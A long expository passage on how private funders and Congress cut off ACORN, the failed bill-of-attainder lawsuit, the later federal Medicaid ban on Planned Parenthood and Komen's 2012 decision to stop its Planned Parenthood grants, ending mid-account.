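Two donors with close ties to ACORN helped fill the gap in 2008. One was Drummond Pike, whose $738,000 covered what the Rathke family still owed. The other was Forest City Ratner, the developer planning Atlantic Yards, a huge Brooklyn project that ACORN had publicly backed in return for a promise of affordable housing.

The developer Forest City Ratner agreed to lend ACORN $1 million at 2 percent interest and to give it $500,000 "to pay back health fund and to use for other transition costs", according to notes of an August 15, 2008 ACORN meeting quoted in Atlantic Yards Report (2008). The developer paid $300,000 of the grant that August, $100,000 in August 2009 and $100,000 in August 2010, all to an affiliate called the ACORN Institute (Atlantic Yards Report 2010). The final payment came about five months after ACORN had announced its closure. Forest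 City Ratner supported ACORN for commercial reasons, and the scandals did little to change that.

Rathke, who was at odds with the new leadership, later described the loan as bridge money that Lewis desperately needed while she waited "for funders to grow a backbone" (Chief Organizer's *ACORN's Bankruptcy*, 2010). Some funders had meanwhile set up a network to monitor ACORN's reforms, but by Eisenberg's account the network produced no money. Rathke similarly complained that donors had gained "the whip hand" over ACORN without committing to reward good behavior. He had lost his own job in the same crisis, so his view of the donors isn't neutral, but Eisenberg, who had criticized Rathke's management, also thought the funders had failed ACORN.

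Needmor, by contrast, stopped paying, reviewed ACORN's reforms and made a decision within about four months. Members of a network that monitors a grantee without promising anything can put off that decision indefinitely, while the grantee has to pay for reforms out of falling income.

### After the videos

Bank of America was the first big private partner to leave publicly after the videos. In late September 2009, in response to questions from The Wall Street Journal, it said it had "suspended current commitments" to ACORN Housing and would sign no further agreements with ACORN or its affiliates until it had assessed their operations, according to Fox News' *Bank of America Pulls Back From ACORN Work*. The bank and ACORN Housing had worked together for years to prevent foreclosures.

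The bank faced pressure from members of Congress as well as from reporters. It suspended its work with ACORN as three House Republicans were asking it and 13 other financial institutions to account for all their dealings with the group, according to CBS News' *Bank of America Suspends Work With ACORN*. The request, House Oversight Committee Republicans' *Letter Requesting Information Regarding Funding Of ACORN Activity* (2009), is dated September 25 and set a deadline of October 15. It also asked each company how it judged whether such arrangements were consistent with its "brand and risk profile". JPMorgan Chase, a past donor, said that it had no regular working relationship with ACORN, according to a Wall Street Journal report copied in Common Sense Times' *Acorn Loses Bank of America Backing* (2009).

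Citibank and the Service Employees International Union also cut off support until Scott Harshbarger finished his investigation, according to Shelterforce's *How Did the Media Fail ACORN and Organizing* (2010), an essay sympathetic to ACORN. The union's departure may have been the costliest, since its $4 million in 2006–07 averaged $2 million a year, more than CCHD and Annie E. Casey gave together. Harshbarger's report came out in December, but there is no sign that the union or either bank came back.

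The Robin Hood Foundation, a New York charity whose grant to ACORN was due to end that October, told NewsBusters that it was reviewing whether to continue funding "in light of recent allegations". A funder in that position could leave without an announcement by letting its grant run out.

A few funders kept supporting ACORN. A program of the Community Foundation for the National Capital Region, in Washington, had given ACORN $50,000 that summer to organize the parents of high-school students and had no plans to change the terms, according to the Post article in Atlantic Yards Report. ACORN told the Post that some funders, including Needmor, had increased their support. NPR reported in early October that the California Endowment, a health foundation, was about to approve a new $500,000 grant, so at least one large foundation was still willing to fund ACORN after seeing the videos.

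ACORN also appealed to the public. Lewis wrote to donors, "We need your help to survive." Headquarters sent field offices a plea titled "Will ACORN survive?", hoping to make up for about $2 million in lost government money, according to Tribes' *ACORN Activists Refuse to Buckle to Video Scandal* (2009). An ACORN official reported a "huge outpouring" of online donations but could not give an amount.

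The other hope was membership dues. ACORN claimed 500,000 members and asked each for $10 a month. If all of them had paid, dues would have raised $60 million a year, more than twice ACORN's budget, so most members can't have been paying in full.

### Offices, chapters and bankruptcy

ACORN had been shrinking before the videos. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Acorn Scales Back Operations Amid Recession and Scandals* (2009) reported on September 21, eleven days after the first video, that ACORN had closed 40 percent of its centers since a peak of 105 two years earlier. Brian Kettenring, an ACORN spokesman, said the recession was the main reason, while former members told the Los Angeles Times that the scandals had hurt as well. Kettenring had a reason to prefer the recession as an explanation, since it didn't imply that funders distrusted ACORN. But Eisenberg had reported office closures and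 layoffs as early as October 2008, so the videos can't explain most of the shrinkage.

ACORN's income had also fallen by about half or more before O'Keefe and Giles published their first video. ACORN took in $46.1 million in 2008 and $16.2 million in 2009, according to the court filings in Fox News' *ACORN Bankruptcy Filing Raises New Questions and Concerns*. The video appeared when 69 percent of 2009 was over. Even if all of the 2009 income had arrived by then, ACORN would have been taking in about $23.5 million a year, roughly half the 2008 level.

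Funders had lost less faith than that drop suggests. 2008 was an election year, and some of that year's income was probably for voter registration that would have ended anyway. The $46.1 million is also nearly double the $25 million budget that officials usually quoted, and the filings may count money that passed through ACORN to other groups.

The decline after the videos was much steeper. In the first ten months of 2010, ACORN took in $1.57 million. By early October 2009, its Florida headquarters had already cut its paid staff from 14 to six and stopped taking new clients. The California chapter re-formed in January 2010 as the Alliance of Californians for Community Empowerment, and the New York chapter became New York Communities for Change soon after. Nonprofit Quarterly's *ACORN Down, But Are They Out* noted that these departures would leave the national body without its members or the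 resources of its better-funded affiliates.

By March 19, at least 15 of the 30 state chapters had disbanded in the previous six months and had no plans to re-form, according to *Acorn on Brink of Bankruptcy, Officials Say* (Urbina, 2010). The board decided that weekend to close the remaining affiliates and field offices.

On November 2, 2010, ACORN filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells the organization's remaining assets and it shuts down. Lipman (2010), in *Political Scandals Push ACORN Into Ch. 7*, puts ACORN's own debts at more than $4 million. ACORN and six affiliates together owed more than $8.6 million and had $218,709 in cash. The largest creditor was Forest City Ratner, which stood to lose its $1 million loan. ACORN also owed 21 state governments nearly $1.2 million in taxes, insurance and other charges.

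In a statement published by Common Dreams (2010), Lewis blamed the pressure and cost of defending ACORN in multiple investigations. Rathke read the filings and disagreed. He thought that less than $1.5 million of the debt was "hard" and that the real cause was cash flow, because funders and friends had deserted ACORN. The figures fit his explanation better. Law firms, including Harshbarger's, were among the unpaid creditors, but ACORN's income fell by more than $14 million from 2009 to 2010, several times its total debt. Rathke also claimed that income from members continued "right to the end" or until they moved to the new state groups. That is compatible with the fall in income only if dues to the national body were small by then.

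### Who paid for the successor groups?

In the months before the filing, ACORN sold its contact lists, computers and furniture to 16 community organizations, many of them run by former ACORN staff. One paid $20,000 and another $410. Critics saw the sales as a trick, and Matthew Vadum of the Capital Research Center predicted that ACORN would return "when it believes it is safe to do so", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Will Acorn Become a National Unit Again*.

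The funders who backed the new groups were mostly local or had stayed with ACORN. By April 2010 the California group had raised nearly $1 million from four foundations in the state, including the California Endowment. Needmor was supporting the new groups in Texas and Florida. The New York group was planning a fundraiser, and many elected officials were inviting guests to it, according to Atlantic Yards Report (2010).

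The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the big national foundations had given the California group nothing by then. Ford said it had received no requests from former affiliates but would consider groups that met its "high standards for fiscal responsibility, governance, and ethics". Marguerite Casey didn't immediately return the Chronicle's calls. The California group's director expected to apply to Ford soon and thought the national money would come back as funders gained confidence in the new organization.

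The new groups were smaller. The Texas Organizing Project had 12 employees, down from 25 when it was part of ACORN, and worked out of a union hall in Houston because it had no office. Steve Kest, ACORN's former executive director, expected most successors to be "very wary" of federal money. Funders could now support a Texas group without being held responsible for what happened in Baltimore or New Orleans. This removed the difficulty that had led CCHD to stop funding all 40 affiliates at once.

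### Would ACORN have recovered without the videos?

John Atlas, ACORN's historian, told the Chronicle that ACORN "would have recovered had it not been for" the videos. Common Dreams' *Why ACORN Fell* (2010), another sympathetic account, makes much the same case. It describes funders leaving after the embezzlement, after the videos and after Congress voted to cut off ACORN. Only a handful left after the embezzlement, it argues, while others asked for better management, which Lewis was already working on. The vote in Congress then gave cautious foundations an excuse to leave.

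Needmor returned after about four months. Eisenberg, who had spoken to some of ACORN's main funders, wrote in October 2008 that ACORN's response had apparently satisfied many donors, and he expected others to follow Needmor. If Ford did approve a $500,000 award in 2009, the largest foundation on the list was also returning.

But funders were slow to return. Four funders in the table had stopped paying at a known date before the videos: CCHD, Needmor, Ford and Annie E. Casey. By September 2009, fifteen months after the embezzlement became public, only Needmor is known to have resumed funding. ACORN also seems not to have finished fixing the financial controls Ford had complained about. In December 2009 Harshbarger was still recommending that it hire a qualified chief operating and financial officer, a comptroller and in-house auditors, according to Proskauer. ACORN needed money to hire those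 people, but foundations wanted to see such controls before they gave any.

The speed of the decline fits Atlas's account better. ACORN lost 40 percent of its offices in the two years before the videos, during a severe recession, and half of its state chapters disbanded in the six months after them. Without the videos, the New York and California chapters would have had much less reason to drop the ACORN name, and the union and the banks would have had no inquiry to wait for. ACORN would probably still have been open at the end of 2010.

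It is much more doubtful that ACORN would have regained its 2008 size and its national foundation money. Its debts, the recession and its unfinished financial controls all predated the videos, and CCHD had made its funding cutoff permanent ten months before the first video appeared.

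## How did Congress cut off ACORN, and later Planned Parenthood?

Private funders left ACORN over about a year and a half, but the federal government cut it off within three weeks of the first video. On September 11, 2009, the day after the video came out, the Census Bureau dropped ACORN as a partner in publicizing the 2010 census. Later that month the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) stopped working with ACORN to provide free help with tax returns. Both agencies left because of the bad publicity, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's ruling in *Acorn v. United States* (2010), a lawsuit ACORN later brought. GAO lists no direct grants to ACORN from the agencies' parent departments in fiscal years 2005 to 2009, so ACORN probably lost the agencies' endorsement rather than funding.

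On September 14 the Senate voted 83 to 7 to keep housing money from ACORN. Republicans held 40 seats, so at least 43 of the 83 votes came from Democrats and their allies. Senator Kit Bond, a Republican, spoke of an "endemic and systemwide culture of fraud and abuse", and supporters of the ban read Issa's staff report, which called ACORN a criminal enterprise, into the record. Three days later the House voted 345 to 75 to block all federal funds for ACORN.

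Neither vote took effect at once, but on October 1 Congress passed a ban that did. Section 163, a single sentence in a stopgap spending law to keep the government running, barred federal money from going to ACORN or "any of its affiliates, subsidiaries, or allied organizations". Congress did not list those groups.

On October 7 Peter Orszag, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending, told agencies to give no money to ACORN or its related groups and to suspend existing contracts where the law allowed. Agencies also had to make sure that their grantees and contractors passed no federal money on to ACORN. Justice Department lawyers later clarified that agencies could still pay what they owed under binding contracts that predated the ban.

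### What the ban stopped

The $48.4 million that GAO counted covers 73 direct awards and 44 that came through another grantee. More than half of the money, about $25 million, was a 2008 award to ACORN Housing to counsel people facing foreclosure. NeighborWorks, a housing nonprofit that Congress created and funds, made the award and later took back or canceled $6.2 million of it.

The total also includes money that had little to do with ACORN. GAO counted awards to the Tides Center, a nonprofit that houses other groups' projects, because an ACORN executive had sat on its board. The awards included $581,839 from NASA for planetary astronomy and several grants for teaching Chinese and Arabic to high-school students.

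Agencies were poorly equipped to vouch for ACORN. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued about 14,000 grants a year but had enough staff to monitor only about 5,000. About half of the 31 agencies that GAO questioned either did not collect information on the money their grantees passed on or could not search that information properly. In November 2009, FEMA rescinded a $997,482 fire-safety grant to the ACORN Institute because of section 163.

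By the end of December, Congress had written the ban into five sections of the spending laws for fiscal 2010. One kept the reference to affiliates and allies, and the other four covered only ACORN and its subsidiaries. Together they applied to 27 of the 31 agencies, 24 of them under the narrower wording. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, was one of the four agencies without a ban in its annual law.

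### How the cut spread beyond the law

All 27 agencies took some action, usually an e-mail or memo to staff. Eleven acted at least partly because GAO asked them what they had done, and GAO did not begin that review until August 2010.

Some agencies described a broader ban than Congress had written. In April 2011 the Defense Department told its staff that the ban covered ACORN's affiliates and allies, although the department's spending law covered only ACORN and its subsidiaries. Three days later a new spending law for the department took effect without any ban. Since October 2010 the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had required prospective grantees to certify that they had no relationship with ACORN and to report any future relationship within 15 days. ACORN filed for bankruptcy in November 2010.

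The National Science Foundation advised its staff that ACORN's subsidiaries appeared to be the groups with "ACORN" in their names. This test was easier to apply, but several groups had already changed their names.

The uncertainty over who counted as an ally was a particular problem for housing groups. New York Acorn Housing Company controlled more than 140 buildings with 1,200 apartments and received some federal housing money through New York State's Housing Finance Agency. After the videos, several states suspended funding to ACORN and its affiliates. By June 2010 at least one, presumably New York, had restored the housing company's money. In July 2010, nine months after the first ban, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) concluded that the company was not an affiliate, subsidiary or ally of ACORN.

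ACORN Housing, by then called Affordable Housing Centers of America, had a similar problem. NeighborWorks asked GAO whether it could legally fund the group. On September 29, 2010, GAO decided that it could, because the group no longer had financial or organizational ties to ACORN. NeighborWorks had good reason to be cautious, since an official who funded a banned group would break federal law but faced no comparable penalty for turning down an eligible one.

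### ACORN v. United States

ACORN, the ACORN Institute and the New York housing company sued on November 12, 2009. They claimed the ban violated the First Amendment and their right to due process. They mainly argued that the ban was a bill of attainder, a law that declares an identifiable person or group guilty and punishes them without a trial. The Constitution forbids such laws, partly to keep Congress from doing the work of the courts.

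Jonathan Turley, a lawyer who had won the last major case of this kind, thought the claim was plausible. He was surprised that Congress had not waited for a court to rule on the many allegations against ACORN (Turley, 2009, *ACORN sues Congress over ban on federal funds*).

By the time of the appeal, the government did not dispute that Congress had singled ACORN out or that it had done so without a trial. The case therefore depended on whether losing federal money was a punishment. Courts use three tests:

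- **Historical:** does the burden resemble the punishments that legislatures used to impose, such as death, banishment or exclusion from a profession?
- **Functional:** given how heavy the burden is, does it reasonably serve some purpose other than punishment?
- **Motivational:** does the legislative record show an intent to punish?

Judge Nina Gershon, of the federal district court in Brooklyn, blocked section 163 on December 11, 2009, a week before it was due to expire. Congress passed new bans the same month, and ACORN amended its complaint to challenge them. On March 10, 2010, in *Association of Community Organizations for Reform Now v. United States*, Gershon (2010) ruled for ACORN on all three tests and permanently blocked the bans.

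The rulings helped ACORN little in practice. After the December ruling, OMB e-mailed the agencies' lawyers but did not tell them to inform grantees and subcontractors, who might have heard about the ban but not the injunction. Orszag (2010) told agencies about the March decision in *District Court ruling on appropriations provisions*, but the appeals court put that decision on hold on April 2. The annual bans were therefore out of force for only about three weeks, during which ACORN's board decided to close its remaining offices.

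On appeal, the government also argued that ACORN could not sue the Defense Department because it had never sought defense money. The Second Circuit disagreed, because a law naming ACORN as ineligible affected its reputation with "other agencies, states, and private donors". This ruling on ACORN's right to sue did not depend on proof that any particular donor had left.

ACORN won that point but lost the appeal. On August 13, 2010, three judges unanimously held that the bans were not punishment. Under the historical test, they reasoned that withholding money is not a traditional punishment and that ACORN had no property right to grants it had not yet received. In a 1946 case, the Supreme Court had struck down a law cutting off the pay of named government employees. The judges said that case was different because Congress had secretly tried the employees for subversion and because ACORN was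 a corporation. They also doubted ACORN's claim that the bans were a "corporate death sentence", since only 10 percent of its funding came from the federal government.

Under the functional test, the government said that Congress wanted to protect taxpayers' money from a badly run organization while investigations continued. ACORN replied that other contractors had similar problems, that the ban covered too many related groups, and that Congress had bypassed the usual rules for dealing with mismanaged grantees. It also objected that the ban would last all year even if GAO's audit went well. The judges thought that the broad wording made the law look less like a punishment of one group, and that ACORN's sprawling structure justified it. They added that Congress could change the law if the audit went well.

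The judges also found too little evidence that Congress meant to punish ACORN. House members had called it "this crooked bunch" and placed it in the "criminal hall of fame". Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat who opposed the bans, said Congress had made itself "prosecutor, judge and jury". But the judges required "unmistakable evidence" of that intent in Congress as a whole, and angry speeches by a few members were not enough.

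The court's decision is persuasive about the direct loss of federal money but weaker about the consequences. The 10 percent figure leaves out the private and state money that a federal ban might drive away, though the same judges had just accepted that the ban affected ACORN's reputation with donors and states. They considered this effect less severe than ACORN claimed because at least one state had resumed funding the New York housing company. That is weak evidence, since the company's apartments still needed managing whatever happened to ACORN. Congress carried most of the bans into fiscal 2011 without waiting for GAO's final report.

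A law professor on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy thought precedent plausibly supported both Gershon's ruling and its reversal, because the Supreme Court had decided so few cases on the Bill of Attainder Clause. The appeals court sent the First Amendment and due process claims back to Gershon. She put them on hold in May 2011 while ACORN, by then bankrupt, asked the Supreme Court to hear the attainder case. The Supreme Court declined that June, according to SCOTUSblog's *ACORN v. United States*.

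### The 2015 videos of Planned Parenthood

On July 14, 2015, the Center for Medical Progress, an anti-abortion group led by David Daleiden, began releasing undercover recordings of its members posing as buyers of fetal tissue and discussing payments with Planned Parenthood staff. Daleiden accused Planned Parenthood of selling the tissue for profit, which is a federal crime. Planned Parenthood apologized for one doctor's tone but denied the accusation, saying clinics only recovered their costs, as the law allows. In January 2016 a Texas grand jury brought no charges against Planned Parenthood and instead indicted Daleiden and a colleague. Prosecutors later dropped those charges.

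Republicans controlled both houses of Congress in 2015, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate. On August 3, a bill to end Planned Parenthood's federal funding got 53 votes. In September, Senate leaders put a funding ban into a stopgap spending bill, a method that had worked against ACORN, but only 47 senators voted to advance it.

Republicans then turned to reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. In January 2016, President Obama vetoed a reconciliation bill that included a one-year ban. In 2017, with a Republican president in office, the House passed another reconciliation bill with a ban. This ban covered abortion providers that met several conditions, including having received more than $350 million in Medicaid payments in fiscal 2014. Only Planned Parenthood met all of them, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for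 the First Circuit's decision in *Planned Parenthood Federation of America Inc. et al v. Kennedy et al* (2025). The Senate rejected its own version that July, 51 to 49. Members introduced more bills in 2023 and 2025, some with "Defund Planned Parenthood" in the title, but none became law.

### The 2025 Medicaid ban

The ban finally passed as section 71113 of the budget law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025. For one year, it barred federal Medicaid money from going to any "prohibited entity", defined as a provider that met all of these conditions:

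- it was a tax-exempt charity;
- it was an "essential community provider" working mainly in family planning and reproductive health;
- it provided abortions beyond a few exceptions;
- it had received more than $800,000 from Medicaid in fiscal 2023.

The Hyde Amendment already barred federal Medicaid funding for most abortions. The new law stopped payments for everything else, such as contraception and cancer screening.

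The law does not name Planned Parenthood, but 37 of its 47 member organizations met the conditions. The only other providers that did were Maine's Family Planning Association and Health Imperatives in Massachusetts. The law also covered the "affiliates" of a prohibited entity without defining the word, much as section 163 had done with ACORN. So Planned Parenthood's other ten members, which provided no abortions or received too little from Medicaid, could not be sure whether the law covered them.

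The ban the House passed would have lasted ten years, according to *Planned Parenthood* (2026), an article on the German site f-news.de. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what reconciliation bills may contain, forced Republicans to shorten it to one year, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Planned Parenthood regains access to federal funds as GOP ban expires*.

Planned Parenthood's national office and its Massachusetts and Utah members sued on July 7, 2025, claiming among other things that the law was a bill of attainder. Judge Indira Talwani, of the federal district court in Massachusetts, temporarily blocked the law the same day. Later that month she granted longer-lasting injunctions, first for members that did not meet the conditions and then, on July 28, for all members (Talwani, 2025, *Memorandum & Order*). She thought the law probably was a punishment because it forced clinics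 to give up either abortions or Medicaid patients, two central parts of their work. It also did little to keep public money from abortion, since federal law already barred most such payments and the ban affected almost no other abortion providers.

The appeals court suspended her injunctions on September 11 and overturned them on December 12. The judges relied on the ACORN ruling in saying that withholding appropriations is not a traditional punishment and that corporations may differ from individuals. They accepted that the law placed a severe burden on the clinics and that some members of Congress wanted to defund Planned Parenthood. But they held that the law was not a punishment, because punishment is for past conduct and this law set a condition for future money, which a clinic could meet by ending abortions. All three judges were Biden appointees, according to Courthouse News, so the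 result is hard to attribute to party loyalty.

The comparison makes ACORN's legal defeat look more debatable. The ACORN bans did not specify how the organization could become eligible again, and the speeches in Congress were largely about what it had already done. The First Circuit said that a call to defund is not a call to punish "unless linked to some prior act", and many of the calls to defund ACORN were linked to such acts. But the government's case against ACORN was stronger in one respect, because ACORN had admitted serious mismanagement.

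The First Circuit ruled only on the temporary injunctions, and the lawsuit went back to Talwani's court, according to Bloomberg Government's *First Circuit Reverses Block on Trump's Planned Parenthood Cuts* (2025). The ban expired on July 4, 2026. By Planned Parenthood's count, almost 30 of its roughly 600 health centers had closed because of the ban, and Medicaid visits had fallen by 25 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Planned Parenthood Can Access Medicaid Funds Again as Congress Lets Ban Expire*. Other funding cuts in the same period probably account for some of the closures.

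Press reports put the money at stake at around $800 million a year, which is probably too high for the ban alone. Planned Parenthood reported $832 million in government reimbursements and grants for the year before the ban, 38 percent of its revenue, but not all of it was federal Medicaid money. Eleven Democratic-led states also spent their own money to keep affected clinics open, according to Truthout's *Planned Parenthood's Funding Ban Ended*.

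Payments did not resume everywhere, because Texas, Arkansas, Mississippi, Missouri and South Carolina had already excluded Planned Parenthood from their Medicaid programs. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* that patients cannot sue in federal court to force a state to let them use Medicaid at the provider they choose. States that exclude Planned Parenthood now face less risk of a lawsuit.

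By mid-November 2026 Congress had not renewed the federal ban. Republicans had dropped an extension from an immigration-enforcement bill earlier in the year. In July, Quarshie (2026) reported in *Anti-abortion leaders face hard task of defunding Planned Parenthood* that House Republicans were unlikely to include one in their next reconciliation bill either. Democrats then won both houses in the November elections and will take control in January 2027.

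Anti-abortion groups want a ten-year ban before then. On November 10, Senator Josh Hawley refused to vote for John Thune as Republican leader and accused the party of abandoning anti-abortion voters by not pursuing a second ban, according to Ertelt's *Josh Hawley Refuses to Vote for Republican Leader John Thune* (2026). On November 18, Thune was still unsure whether Republicans had the votes for another reconciliation bill, which they were considering mainly for defense spending, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*.

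### Why one ban took weeks and the other took ten years

Section 163 became law 21 days after the first ACORN video, and section 71113 almost exactly ten years after the first of Daleiden's. The second ban took much longer mainly because Democrats supported the ban on ACORN but opposed the one on Planned Parenthood. Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency in 2009 and could have stopped the ACORN ban, but most voted for it over the objections of Durbin and Senator Patrick Leahy. Republicans had to pass the Planned Parenthood ban almost alone, which required the House, the presidency and a Senate majority willing to use reconciliation at the same time. They had these in 2017 but still fell short in the Senate. In 2025 they passed a one-year ban.

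Democrats had more reason to protect Planned Parenthood than ACORN. Support for abortion rights was central to their party, and Planned Parenthood's clinics had served over two million patients in fiscal 2023. Medicaid paid for half of those patients' visits, so a ban would disrupt care for many voters. Most of ACORN's federal money paid for housing work that other nonprofits could do. By the time of the vote on its funding, ACORN had also admitted hiding an embezzlement, been in a recent fight over voter registration, and just fired employees over the videos. Planned Parenthood disputed the accusation against it from the start.

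Timing also hurt ACORN. The videos of ACORN came out three weeks before the end of the federal fiscal year, when Congress had to pass a spending law and could add a sentence to it with little debate. Republicans had the same opportunity in September 2015 but lacked the votes, and the Senate's 60-vote rule gave Planned Parenthood time to answer the accusations. The Texas grand jury took six months to reach its decision, and by the same point in its own case ACORN had already decided to close.

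## Why did Komen stop funding Planned Parenthood, and why did it reverse within days?

In 2011 the House of Representatives voted to cut Planned Parenthood's federal funding, and the Senate rejected the cut. Opponents of abortion were also pressing Planned Parenthood's private funders. Komen was vulnerable to this pressure because it depended on public donations, and late that year it decided to get out of the dispute by ending its grants. It reversed the decision three days after the news broke. By then its own affiliates, members of Congress and thousands of donors had objected to the decision more forcefully than opponents of abortion had ever objected to the grants.

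### The cost of staying

Curves, a chain of women's gyms, stopped sponsoring Komen in 2004 because Komen affiliates had given money to local Planned Parenthood clinics. Nancy Brinker, Komen's founder, defended the grants in her 2010 memoir. She wrote that Planned Parenthood's clinics were often the only places where the grants could reach poor and rural women, and that "we were not about to turn our backs on these women", according to HuffPost's *Susan G. Komen Head Nancy Brinker Defended PPFA In Memoir*.

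Catholic dioceses in several states had protested against Komen since 2005, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2012). The Archdiocese of St. Louis issued a statement against Komen in 2007, and the Diocese of Little Rock, Arkansas, used it as the basis for its own in February 2008. The Little Rock diocese discouraged parishes and schools from donating or joining the Race for the Cure. It also encouraged Catholics to write to Komen's headquarters asking it to stop funding Planned Parenthood, according to the Archdiocese of Baltimore.

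No Komen affiliate in Arkansas or Missouri had funded Planned Parenthood, according to Health Care Ethics USA, a Catholic journal. Critics still held affiliates there responsible for other affiliates' grants, so an affiliate could not protect itself by turning down its local clinic. Only a national rule could answer the protests everywhere, which helps explain why Komen eventually imposed one.

Some critics argued that a grant for breast exams frees up other money for Planned Parenthood to spend on abortions. Two ethicists from Catholic health organizations considered this argument in 2008 and found no evidence for it. They concluded that Catholic hospitals could work with Komen and warned that a public refusal would itself cause scandal.

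Other critics objected to any association with Planned Parenthood. LifeWay Christian Resources, a Southern Baptist publisher, sold a pink Bible that raised $1 a copy for Komen. It withdrew the Bible in December 2011, after the American Life League, an anti-abortion group, publicized 18 Komen affiliates' links to Planned Parenthood, according to Foust's *LifeWay pulls Bible benefiting Susan G. Komen*. LifeWay's president, Rainer (2011), accepted that Komen's money paid only for breast-cancer work but did not want "even an indirect relationship" with Planned Parenthood. Komen already restricted its grants to breast health, so it could satisfy him only by ending its relationship with Planned Parenthood.

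Ending the Planned Parenthood grants would not have satisfied all of Komen's critics. In July 2011, Bishop Leonard Blair of Toledo, Ohio, told Catholics to find alternatives to Komen for their fundraising. He objected to both the grants and Komen's openness to embryonic stem-cell research, according to Catholic News Agency (2011).

The extent of the bishops' pressure is disputed. Reuters reported that all 11 of Ohio's bishops had turned against Komen and that such pressure "helped sway" its leaders (Center for Health Journalism, *Reuters*, 2012). But the director of the bishops' own state conference said in July 2011 that they had set no policy as a group (Toledo Blade, *Bishop of Toledo bars assistance to Komen group*, 2011). The bishop of Cleveland had said a year earlier that he was satisfied with how Komen used the money it raised in his diocese.

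The losses that anyone quantified were small. The Bible sales were supposed to bring in $25,000, according to SIECUS's *Komen Foundation Backs Off Decision to Cut Ties with Planned Parenthood*, while Komen's gross income was more than $470 million a year. Karen Handel, the executive at the center of the dispute, later said that Planned Parenthood's growing political role was hurting Komen's fundraising, but she gave no amount. The Catholic Church also stood to lose money if it broke with Komen, which gave $7.4 million to Catholic universities, hospitals and charities in 2011, nearly 11 times what it gave Planned Parenthood.

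### How Komen decided to leave

John Hammarley, a former communications adviser at Komen, told The Atlantic that officials had begun discussing how to distance the charity from Planned Parenthood about a year before the dispute and had analyzed the likely public reaction. According to International Business Times, he thought the board had hoped the issue "would go away" if Komen gave in to anti-abortion groups.

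Handel joined Komen as senior vice president for public policy in April 2011. She had run for governor of Georgia the year before as an opponent of abortion and of Planned Parenthood. Her Republican rival, Nathan Deal, still accused her of being soft on abortion because, as a county commissioner in 2005, she had voted to give Planned Parenthood more than $400,000 for services other than abortion. Komen's recruiters evidently expected Planned Parenthood to be part of the job. Ari Fleischer, a former White House press secretary and a friend of Brinker's, helped interview candidates and asked at least one how Komen should handle Planned Parenthood, according to The Forward's *Fleischer, Komen — and an Alternative?*.

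Handel said Komen had been under pressure for years and that she "was asked to look at options" for moving it to "neutral ground", according to the Los Angeles Times (2012). Her book about the dispute, *Planned Bullyhood*, describes an argument inside Komen. Some colleagues wanted to defend Planned Parenthood and talked of stopping the "Crazy Catholics". Brinker, who supported abortion rights and had served on a local Planned Parenthood board, kept repeating, "This is not our fight." These quotations come from a friendly review of the book in The Washington Times (2012) by Cathy Ruse, a former spokeswoman for the US Catholic bishops, so the colleagues' words were relayed by two people who disagreed with them.

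Komen also had reasons unrelated to abortion. It was reviewing its grants to get more measurable results. Some of Planned Parenthood's grants paid for teaching women to examine their own breasts, which Komen no longer recommended, and others paid for clinical exams that Handel said insurance already covered.

A congressional inquiry then gave Komen a quicker way to end its funding. In September 2011 Representative Cliff Stearns, a Florida Republican, began investigating whether Planned Parenthood had spent federal money on abortions, and demanded documents about its finances. Anti-abortion groups had urged him to investigate. Komen adopted a rule against funding any organization under investigation by local, state or federal authorities. The rule let a politician disqualify a grantee by opening an inquiry, whatever the inquiry found. Stearns later said he had played no part in Komen's decision.

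Handel wrote in her resignation letter that the board had reviewed the new criteria in detail in November and nobody had objected. Brinker spoke of "an amazing consensus of opinion" among board members. A source told the Associated Press that Komen sent its affiliates a memo in December highlighting the effect on Planned Parenthood. But staff at the Phoenix affiliate said they hadn't realized the changes would affect only one charity.

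Mollie Williams, who ran Komen's community health programs, resigned immediately after the decision. Three insiders told The Atlantic that she left in protest, according to Mother Jones' *Fallout Over Komen's Planned Parenthood Decision* (2012). Williams would not discuss her departure, but she wrote that no organization should "bow to political pressure" at the expense of its mission.

### Did Komen write the rule to exclude Planned Parenthood?

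Insiders told both the AP and The Atlantic that Komen adopted its criterion about investigations in order to defund Planned Parenthood. According to Facing South's *Komen VP who opposed Planned Parenthood a longtime foe of voting rights* (2012), an anonymous Komen employee told HuffPost that Handel devised the criterion herself and said, "If we just say it's about investigations, we can defund Planned Parenthood." HuffPost said it had seen internal e-mails that confirmed her role.

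The way Komen applied the rule supports the insiders. Planned Parenthood was the only grantee affected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Komen backlash* (2012). Brinker said the rule might affect others but did not name them, according to Lincoln Daily News (2012). Komen also planned to keep funding Planned Parenthood in Denver, in Waco, Texas, and in Orange County, California, where low-income women had few other places to go. These exceptions would have preserved about $250,000 of the $680,000 in grants, including the three largest, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Komen official behind Planned Parenthood funding flap leaves* (2012). They were sensible for patients, but if an investigation made Planned Parenthood unfit for grants, these clinics should have lost theirs too.

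In her letter, Handel denied that anyone's political beliefs had driven the change and said Komen had decided to revise its grants before she arrived. But she also described the new strategy as a way to "exit the controversy surrounding Planned Parenthood", according to Truthout's *Anti-Choice Komen Vice President Karen Handel Resigns*. So Handel and her critics agreed that Komen wanted to be free of the controversy, and they disagreed about whether it acted out of opposition to abortion or to avoid trouble.

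Hammarley was no ally of Handel's, but he dated the first discussions to shortly before she was hired, which supports her on this point. Komen probably already wanted to stop funding Planned Parenthood, and Handel found a way to do it. Handel's own account contradicts Brinker's statement on television that Handel "did not have anything to do with this decision."

### Two explanations in three days

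Komen did not publicly announce the cutoff. The AP broke the story on Tuesday, January 31, 2012. Komen spokeswoman Leslie Aun told the AP that the cutoff resulted from the new rule on investigations, according to the News Tribune. Komen officials did not return calls from KFF Health News on Wednesday as the story spread. Late that night, they released a video in which Brinker said that people had mischaracterized the decision.

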